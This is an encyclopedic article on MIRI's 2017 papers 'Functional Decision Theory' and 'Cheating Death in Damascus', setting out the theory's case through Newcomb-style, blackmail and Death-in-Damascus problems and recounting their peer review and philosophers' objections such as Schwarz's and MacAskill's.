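# "Functional Decision Theory" and "Cheating Death in Damascus": MIRI's 2017 papers and how philosophers received them

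## The two papers, MIRI's announcements and the route through peer review

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI, put it forward in two papers in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote "Functional Decision Theory", and Soares wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus" with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher.

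Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. A common view is that she should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two main theories differ over which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value given that she does it. The two theories lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something it cannot affect. This is rare in ordinary life, where the good news in an act is mostly about what it will cause.

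### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who got 99% of similar past forecasts right put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A. The predictor has since left, and box B is already either full or empty when the agent chooses.

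A follower of EDT asks what she should expect to find, given each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. With these prizes, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A follower of CDT reasons that her choice cannot alter what is in box B. If p is her probability that box B is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. The predictor will nearly always have foreseen this and left box B empty, in which case she gets only $1,000.

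In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) trace the disagreement to a single term. Let K stand for everything the agent's act does not cause, such as the contents of box B. When followers of EDT evaluate an act A, they weight each possible K by its probability given A, written Pr(K | A). Followers of CDT use Pr(K), which is the same for every act.

In some cases EDT has the agent give up money or pleasure merely to avoid a bad sign, which counts against adopting it on the strength of Newcomb's problem alone. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could do better than both theories by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that either is the correct account of rationality. They propose replacing both with FDT, the view that you should choose the output of your decision function that would have the best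 results. Those results include everything that depends on the output, including an accurate forecast of it, so followers of FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Where the theory came from

Yudkowsky was a senior researcher at MIRI in 2017 and Soares was its executive director. Levinstein held posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. According to his Illinois staff profile, he later worked on keeping advanced AI in line with human values, alongside his work on decision theory. MIRI proposed FDT as a general-purpose decision theory that would give a simpler rule for maximising expected utility in practice and a more satisfying philosophical account of rational choice. But MIRI granted in a note to its first announcement that "no particular model of decision theory is yet entirely satisfactory".

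That announcement, MIRI's *New paper: "Cheating Death in Damascus"* (2017), places FDT after two earlier proposals. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, first discussed in 2009, already had agents take account of predictors who reason as they do, but MIRI now held that it "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". The alleged mistake shows up in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent who sees tails and treats the outcome as settled refuses to pay. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, this refusal is why MIRI moved on from timeless decision theory.

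Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, the agent pays. A follower of UDT chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do on each thing she might observe. She picks the policy that looks best given the beliefs she held before observing anything. Before the toss, paying on tails is worth $4,950 on average, while refusing is worth nothing.

MIRI described FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory, UDT. By then the name "UDT" covered several different ideas, and MIRI wanted an umbrella term that carried fewer philosophical commitments and was easier to explain to outsiders. Most of the theory had been developed in unpublished conversation and on the internet, so the 2017 papers served partly to present it in a form philosophers could referee.

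### The two announcements

MIRI published the first post on 18 March 2017. Its boldest claim was that Soares and Levinstein show that, in every case in the paper, "FDT outperforms all earlier theories in utility gained".

This is too strong if taken case by case. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) reports that EDT and FDT give the same answer in several of its problems, including Death on Olympus. In its blackmail case, where EDT fails, CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay. The paper also compares FDT only with CDT and EDT, not with timeless decision theory or UDT. It does support a claim about the whole set of cases, which is that FDT gives the answer Soares and Levinstein favour in all of them, while CDT gives an answer they reject in some and EDT does so in another. MIRI said roughly this further down the same post.

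In the post, MIRI acknowledged a difficulty that it called the theory's "main wrinkle". A function has only one output for a given input, but an agent who follows FDT must compare what would happen if her decision function gave different outputs. All but one of these suppositions are logically impossible. Philosophers call a "what if" of this kind a counterpossible. MIRI compared it to asking how the world would look if different numbers were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Mathematicians presumably do something similar when they consider an unproved conjecture, but MIRI conceded that it was unclear how to formalise this. Logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical conjectures, did not solve the problem, because it was unclear how to get from those probabilities to the expected utility of an inconsistent scenario.

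Readers questioned this point, and on 7 April MIRI published edited excerpts from an exchange about it between Soares and an unnamed correspondent as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). The title summarizes Soares's answer. He argues that an agent who goes through her options and picks the best one makes it contradictory for her procedure to end in a worse one, so deciding simply consists of considering outcomes that will turn out to be inconsistent.

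The second post, MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"* (2017), followed on 22 October and made more specific claims. It said that followers of FDT gain more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion problem (where a harmless pleasure is merely a sign of disease), and more than both in a problem about a stranded hitchhiker. MIRI also called the new paper the most complete stand-alone introduction to the theory. It repeated its concession, now in a note rather than the main text, that counterpossible reasoning is poorly understood in theory and still lacks a formal representation, though it seems "entirely feasible in practice". MIRI added that FDT's rivals are in the same position, because a follower of CDT who is going to take two boxes must also evaluate the impossible case in which she takes one. This claim about CDT was later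 disputed.

### One draft, two papers

MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* first, but explained in October that Yudkowsky and Soares had drafted *Functional Decision Theory* before it. Their original draft was much longer, and they cut it down after several rounds of comments from philosophers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* developed from some of the material they cut. Some of the rest appeared in neither paper, including a discussion of decision theories based on formal proofs and a few further problems that MIRI described as "needlessly cruel to CDT".

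In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares set out to explain the whole theory. They introduce it informally, write out algorithms for CDT, EDT and FDT, apply each to the same problems, and then diagnose what they think is wrong with the two older theories. In "Cheating Death in Damascus", Soares and Levinstein argue more narrowly, looking for cases that even a committed opponent should find embarrassing. Most are variants of a story in which Death, a perfect predictor, has an appointment with the agent, who must decide which city to be in. They mention Newcomb's problem mainly to show how FDT handles it, since it makes poor evidence when philosophers disagree about the right answer.

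The Damascus manuscript omits Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the two problems where FDT's advice is hardest to accept. In the first, a driver who is good at reading people rescues a traveller from the desert only if she will pay him once they reach town. Under FDT she pays even when she is safely there and could walk away. In the second, the agent can see the million in box B, and under FDT she still leaves the $1,000. Both problems ask her to give something up for a benefit she already has or can see. *Functional Decision Theory* devotes a section to the hitchhiker. A footnote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* mentions that the authors' favoured version of FDT differs from CDT in "a few more important" ways, which "need not concern us here", and refers the reader to Dai. The omission was tactically sensible in a paper about CDT's failures, but it also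 means that a referee could approve of the paper without considering whether the traveller should pay.

### Workshop, rejection and publication

Soares and Levinstein presented "Cheating Death in Damascus" at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, held at the University of Washington in Seattle on 26–28 May 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares posted "Functional Decision Theory" to the preprint server arXiv in October and revised it on 22 May 2018. They also submitted it to a philosophy journal.

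What happened there is public because the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory and was one of the referees, published the main points of his report on his website as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended that the journal, which he does not name, accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz found this understandable, but thought a few more rounds would probably have made the paper publishable. He also noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions.

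Schwarz also thinks that FDT is wrong, but he did not base his advice to the editors on this, noting that the published papers he reads rarely convince him. He judged papers by whether they make a significant point, make it clearly, place themselves correctly in the existing literature and support their main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first of these criteria.

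Schwarz's complaint about clarity is that Yudkowsky and Soares, for much of the paper, run together two questions that an agent in Newcomb's problem might ask, though they separate them elsewhere. The first is what would happen if she took one box, and the second is what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If the first question is the right one, FDT is a version of CDT, since many causal theorists already define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. The only dispute left would then be over what would happen. If the second is the right one, the theory is new, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the implausible claim that someone who reached for an empty box would find a million dollars in it. The blackmail case shows that they must mean the second. Under FDT, one reason to refuse to pay is that people who would refuse seldom receive threats, so part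 of the value of refusing comes from situations in which there is no threat to refuse. Schwarz advised them to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent performed a particular act.

Schwarz named two close relatives of FDT that the paper he refereed did not mention, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. Both philosophers had started from the same sort of puzzle. (The revised preprint does list a 1994 work by Gauthier among "ideas reminiscent of FDT", but the sentence covers six authors and does not explain how their proposals differ.) He also objected to how the paper treated rival theories. Of the many detailed formulations of CDT, it discusses only Judea Pearl's, which he considers comparatively sketchy. It also uses medical examples against EDT, although EDT's defenders Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had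 argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. A rewrite could fix these faults, but it would not remove his doubts about whether followers of FDT really do better and whether anyone can make sense of its impossible suppositions.

The Damascus paper fared better. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, had accepted it. The paper appeared in May 2020 as Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with the order of the authors reversed.

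The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* changed before publication. In the workshop version and the journal manuscript, CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples", but the printed version drops the word "fatal". The milder wording is easier to defend, given that Schwarz, for one, knew of no case in which he would agree that CDT goes wrong. Another change made the abstract less cautious. The printed version omits the manuscript's closing admission that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

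Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory", the longer paper, seems never to have appeared in a journal. In 2023, Isaacs and Levinstein still listed it without a place of publication, though they listed "Cheating Death in Damascus" as published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

The theory's one appearance in a leading journal was in a paper whose academic co-author, Levinstein, did not believe the theory. In their 2023 paper, Isaacs and Levinstein defend FDT against the charge that its followers, like those of EDT, pay for good news, but they take no position on the theory as a whole, writing "whatever the merits or demerits of FDT". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile essay, at first counted Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, then added a correction reducing the number to zero. The count is a critic's impression,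 not a survey, but the correction is right about Levinstein. He has said that he never believed FDT, though he thought it a fun view, and that he gave most of his credence to CDT when he and Soares wrote the paper. He now leans towards EDT, though he has also argued against it in print.

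## The authors' case for functional decision theory

FDT is based on the claim that a reliable forecaster's earlier prediction depends on what an agent decides now, even though the decision cannot cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence and argue that a rational agent should give it the same weight as causation.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. But anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, because both compute the same function. Both displays depend on that function, in the sense that if its output were different, both would be different.

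Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. But two calculators can be subjunctively linked without any causal connection, even if humans built one and aliens built the other after discovering arithmetic independently. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

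On this view, an agent's way of deciding is also a function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and outputs an act. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect computing the same function, so the forecast and the act both depend on its output. Soares and Levinstein add that the predictor need not simulate anyone. If the predictor consults an appointment book that reliably lists what people will do, the entries also depend on those people's decision functions.

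A predictor can be accurate even if her forecast does not depend on how the agent decides. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Her forecast about a blue-eyed agent would be the same however that agent decides, so an FDT agent with blue eyes takes both boxes.

### The three formulas

Soares and Levinstein write the three theories as versions of a single formula. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility U of an act a is:

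- EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
- FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as box B being full, and u(a, s) is how much the agent values the outcome of doing a in that state. For each state, she multiplies this value by the probability P, then adds up the results (Σ). The theories differ only in the probability they use.

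Under EDT the agent conditions on her act, so P(s | a) is the probability of s given that she does a. The other two formulas use Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which represents an intervention on a graph of what depends on what. To evaluate do(X = x), the agent sets X to x, updates everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest of the graph as it was. Under CDT she sets Act, her physical act, and the arrows stand for causes. Under FDT she sets F, the output of her decision function for the inputs she has, and the arrows stand for subjunctive dependence in general.

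In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT take both boxes because no path in the graph leads from Act to box B. But F has one arrow to Act and another to the forecast, which determines what is in box B. When a follower of FDT sets F to "one box", the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99, and when she sets F to "two boxes", it becomes 0.01. She therefore gets the same expected values as a follower of EDT, but she would ignore the correlation between the act and the forecast if her graph did not link the forecast to F.

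An obvious objection is that she can predict her own choice. If she is nearly certain that she will take one box, she is also nearly certain that box B is full, so it seems she should take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she would take both boxes only if her decision function gave a different output, in which case the forecast would probably have been different too. She therefore does not imagine changing her act while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, though she does not believe that any signal travels back in time. Even without a general account of counterpossibles, they think it is clear enough what to imagine in simple cases like this.

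### Cases against EDT

EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because their decision doesn't cause the lesion and the lesion isn't based on a prediction of it.

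Yudkowsky and Soares include this case only for its historical importance, and call it "badly confused". It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. The philosopher Ellery Eells had defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows her desires gains no further evidence of a lesion from the act of smoking, a reply known as the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that nobody would smoke in a population that followed EDT, so there would be no correlation.

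They therefore rely on a case called XOR Blackmail. (In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter requesting it. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The predictor explains all this in the letter, and the agent receives it.

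A follower of EDT pays because, once she has the letter, paying means there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help. The correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, so even an agent who knows her own desires perfectly pays.

A follower of FDT looks at what each output of her decision function would lead to, with and without termites:

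| Output on receiving the letter | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If t is the probability of termites, the expected loss is t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 from paying and t × $1,000,000 from refusing. Her decision does not affect whether there are termites, so t is the same in both sums, and she refuses. MIRI used this calculation on its blog. In their paper, Soares and Levinstein reach the same verdict but charge the payer an extra $1,000 even when there are termites, although she would then receive no letter and so pay nothing.

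In an exchange that MIRI published in April 2017, Soares's correspondent suggested that refusing to pay is the best plan before the letter arrives, but that paying is best afterward. Soares replied that the agent controls only the circumstances in which letters arrive. If she is disposed to refuse, they come when there are termites, and if she is disposed to pay, they come when there are none. Paying the $1,000 makes the letter a good sign but doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

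The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015), where the stakes make EDT's losses clearer. An AI system that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher sends it a message on the same terms, asking for $100 million. If the system follows EDT, it pays whenever there is no scandal, and its expected loss is about $100.2 million, compared with $600,000 if it would refuse.

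### Cases against CDT

Followers of CDT also refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail, but Yudkowsky and Soares find their reasoning odd. Suppose a follower of CDT has termites, gets the letter and refuses. If you ask her what would have happened had she paid, she will say the letter would still have come, which means a predictor who never errs would have made a mistake. This does no harm here, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same reasoning leads to bad choices elsewhere.

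The main example in "Cheating Death in Damascus" is Death in Damascus, which Soares and Levinstein adapt from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth $1,000 to her, and she survives only if she and Death are in different cities. Death chose his city yesterday, using a perfect forecast of where she would be.

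CDT gives her unstable advice. If she is sure she will stay, she expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks better by $999. If she is sure she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better by $1,001. If she starts out 90% confident that she will stay, she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But this result gives her reason to think she will flee, so she has to revise her prediction of where Death will be and calculate again.

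Soares admits that a machine programmed with the plain CDT formula would crash or loop forever. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, has the agent keep revising her confidence about what she will do until the two options look equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% confident of staying. Joyce then permits either choice, so she may pay $1 to flee to a city where she knows that Death will meet her. Under FDT, she treats Death's location as depending on the output of her decision function. She would die either way, but fleeing would also cost her $1, so she stays.

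Random Coin, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, puts more at stake than the $1 loss that a defender of CDT might dismiss as minor. Travel to either city is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict and use it to choose where she goes. As Wolfgang Schwarz notes in his blog post *Dicing with death*, buying the coin would cut her chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2, yet CDT seems to advise against it.

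Let q be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − q) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × q, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin gives her an even chance of survival wherever Death is, so it is worth $500 minus its $1 price, or $499. She therefore turns it down and dies. Under FDT, each city is worth nothing without the coin because Death would be there, so she buys it.

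This is the most persuasive of the Damascus cases, because the agent gives up a real chance of survival that she knows she can't get any other way. But Soares and Levinstein use it against Joyce's version of CDT and a similar one by Frank Arntzenius, and they acknowledge that another version might recommend the coin.

They designed Death on Olympus to catch every standard version. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is again worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, however, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. Her payoffs are:

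| Agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Going to Olympus is a dominated act because, in every column, it pays less than going to either city. A follower of CDT therefore rules it out, whatever she believes about where Death is. But Death is always where the agent is, so only the outcomes on the diagonal from top left to bottom right can occur. The follower of CDT ends up with nothing in one of the cities, while a follower of FDT climbs the mountain and gets $500.

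Yudkowsky and Soares know that many philosophers will consider it disqualifying for a theory to recommend a dominated act. They reply that an act is dominated only relative to some view of what to hold fixed. A causal theorist holds Death's location fixed while varying the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. If the agent instead holds fixed that Death's forecast matches her choice, the climb is the best act. This shows that the appeal to dominance assumes CDT's way of comparing acts, but it doesn't show that FDT's way is correct. They rely on the payoffs to argue for that.

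EDT also gives the favoured answer in all three Death cases, so these cases count against CDT but don't support FDT over EDT. XOR Blackmail is needed to rule out EDT as well.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares also use Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert, to argue against both older theories at once. In their version, the driver wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, a follower of CDT wouldn't pay, because paying would gain her nothing. A follower of EDT wouldn't pay either, because she would already know she was safe and paying would only be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them behind. A follower of FDT would pay once in town, so she can make the promise honestly and gets the ride.

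In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. Most people think an agent who sees both boxes full should take both. Followers of CDT and EDT do, but followers of FDT take only box B.

The authors hold that the two problems have the same structure. In each, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. The authors suggest that this is because death in the desert is vivid in one story and the money on the table is vivid in the other, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They put little trust in intuitions that change with how a problem is described.

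The calculation for the boxes turns on how FDT handles observations. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who sees a full box sets the probability that it is full to 1. A follower of FDT uses the observation only to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one her function gives on seeing a full box. She then asks how that output affects the whole situation, including what she is likely to see. Assume that she would take both boxes if box B were empty:

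- Leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both on seeing a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that this result does not require subjunctive dependence. They treat FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a policy without conditioning on what she has observed, and she counts logical as well as physical dependence. The first change is enough for the transparent boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an exact copy of herself, a follower of CDT defects even if she chooses by policy, while a follower of FDT cooperates because she also counts the logical dependence between their choices.

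The hitchhiker case is therefore a reason to choose by policy, which other theories can also do. MacDermott and colleagues think a version of EDT that does so is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. This version seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers suspect are ill-defined, such as the smoking lesion. An agent using it would also refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail, because a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever there are no termites and gains her nothing.

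Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for paying the driver and leaving the $1,000. The first concerns precommitment. If they knew about the transparent boxes in advance, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000, since this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as if one had. Acting this way also avoids the foresight and expense that binding requires. They add that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind.

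A causal theorist can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because binding oneself in advance causes the predictor to fill the box, but leaving the $1,000 afterwards does not. Soares concedes that no argument would move a consistent follower of CDT on problems that have already begun. He instead offers another blackmail case to people who are undecided. A researcher who has already copied an AI system's code threatens the system with a virus that would cost it $150 million, and demands $100 million to deactivate the virus. The researcher deploys the virus only when confident that the system will pay. Under CDT, the system has no reason to change itself now, because the researcher already has its old code, and it pays.

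Their second argument starts from the economic principle that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. Wearing it, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and can expect $990,000. A follower of FDT would not pay for the blindfold. Neither would a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes in either version, so the argument counts only against EDT. The principle is also less obvious when someone else reacts to what the agent will know, as the predictor does here.

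Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the third argument, from utility. Followers of FDT nearly always find box B full, while followers of the other two theories nearly always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that a parent would want to hide from a daughter they loved, for fear that she would adopt it and do worse. They say the other two arguments get their force from this one, since there would be nothing wrong with self-binding or blindfolds if they were needed to get good results.

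The argument compares kinds of agent, but among travellers who have reached town, those who leave without paying are $1,000 better off than those who pay. The authors answer that hardly any traveller who would leave without paying reaches town. They claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in what they call fair problems. Critics dispute this restriction, and also whether comparing kinds of agent settles what is rational.

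## Whether followers of the theory do better

Many causal theorists can accept that followers of FDT often end up richer and still deny that they choose well. On this view, we should judge an act by what it can still change. If a predictor rewards people who are disposed to choose badly, those people will do well, but they are still choosing badly. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore that it is sometimes better to be irrational. People who would take both transparent boxes seldom see the million, but the predictor decided whether to put it there before they had a choice to make.

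In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow defends CDT with a simpler example. An agent chooses between two boxes that always hold the same amount. The left box costs $80 and the right box is free. An accurate predictor has put $100 in each box if it expected her to take the left one, and $10 in each if it expected her to take the right. A follower of EDT pays for the left box and leaves with $20, while someone who takes the free box leaves with $10. But a friend who could see inside the boxes would watch the follower of EDT pay $80 for the same amount that the free box contains. Gallow thinks an illusion of control makes paying tempting, because the agent controls what she has reason to believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money itself.

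Gallow's argument is against EDT, but a follower of FDT also pays if the forecast depends on her decision function. She would reply that the friend is imagining her taking the free box while the $100 stays in it, which almost never happens when the predictor is accurate. This is the old disagreement about what to hold fixed when comparing choices, which the example doesn't settle.

### Answers to the counterexamples

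Gallow also defends what CDT implies in Death in Damascus. Whichever city the agent goes to, going to the other would have saved her, and a friend who knew where Death was would tell her to go to the other one. Gallow thinks it is fatalism to conclude that her choice makes no difference because she is sure to die. But the agent has to choose without knowing what the friend would know. Gallow concedes that CDT's advice changes with the agent's predictions about herself and that this is a problem for the theory, and has explored revisions to remove it.

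Schwarz concedes less. The hardest case for him may be one that a reader suggested in 2022. Three pilots with the same information decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. Flying on is best unless cosmic rays have affected one of them, which is very unlikely. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, in which case something has probably gone wrong and diverting is best. Under CDT, it seems, every pilot should therefore vote to divert, even when all of them are fine. Schwarz found this perplexing at first glance, and in a later post he called it "a nice puzzle for Causal Decision Theory". No one in the case predicts anything, so he can't dismiss it as a fantasy about predictors. Under FDT, the pilots fly on if their votes depend on the same function.

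Evidential theorists can already reply to the medical cases as Ahmed and Price do. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, raises a different challenge for them. It describes four problems, starting with a smoking lesion that affects only people's desires and ending with Newcomb's problem. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke in the first, so anyone who takes one box in the last should be able to say where the right answer changes. A follower of FDT can say that it changes once someone makes a forecast that depends on her decision function. She would smoke even if the lesion affected people's decision rules, because other people's decisions make no difference to her health.

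### Blackmail for a dollar

In Schwarz's first case against FDT, a woman has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and she knows she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Under FDT she refuses, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats.

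A commenter named James correctly objected that FDT's recommendation depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin would cost her $100,000. Refusing is then the better policy only if people who would refuse receive fewer than one threat for every 100,000 received by people who would pay. Schwarz accepted this, but replied that under FDT she should still refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough. The recommendation is no easier to accept just because the case is rarer. Schwarz admits that the case isn't much of an objection by itself, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

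He uses a second case, Procreation, to argue that followers of FDT can do worse even over a whole life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him, so under FDT he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT stays childless and is happier.

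Some readers replied that the story is inconsistent, because the father would need a father in the same position, and so on back through the generations. This objection doesn't work, because Schwarz says only that the man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Heighn, a blogger who defends FDT, instead calls the case unfair. A critic answers in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that people who follow CDT still do better, whether or not the case is called unfair.

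Who does better depends on which theory the father followed. If every father follows the same theory as his son, few followers of CDT are ever born, and followers of FDT do better by the son's own preferences. If the father followed FDT whichever theory the son follows, a son who follows CDT benefits from his father's choice without making the same sacrifice. Heighn's complaint has some force against the second version, because the two sons face different consequences as FDT counts them. But a causal theorist would say that the sons face the same choice and that only the one who follows FDT makes himself miserable.

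### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the best-known objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. The Bomb case shows that FDT violates this principle.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted this and put the bomb there. Her error rate is only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. The agent is the last person in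 the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Before the prediction, the expected cost of each policy is:

- Take the left box: D ÷ 10²⁴
- Take the right box: about $100

Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If D is lower, then under FDT she should take the left box, even though she can see the bomb and knows she will burn.

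Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, replied in comments on MacAskill's critique. He compares the objection to calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because it lost. He argues that anyone posing a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does over that whole process. An agent who would take the left box has almost no chance of seeing the bomb. Later defences of FDT mostly make the same point.

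Demski shows that taking the left box is the best policy by a clear standard, but not why the agent should still use that standard once she has read the note. A gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, but the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. Guaranteed Payoffs concerns what she should do at that point, so on this question Demski restates the disagreement.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, made a more useful reply by asking what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes the left box, and the predictor leaves it empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows the predictor was wrong. Her choice on seeing the bomb doesn't affect the prediction, so under UDT she should pay the $100. This fully answers the objection for that version of the case.

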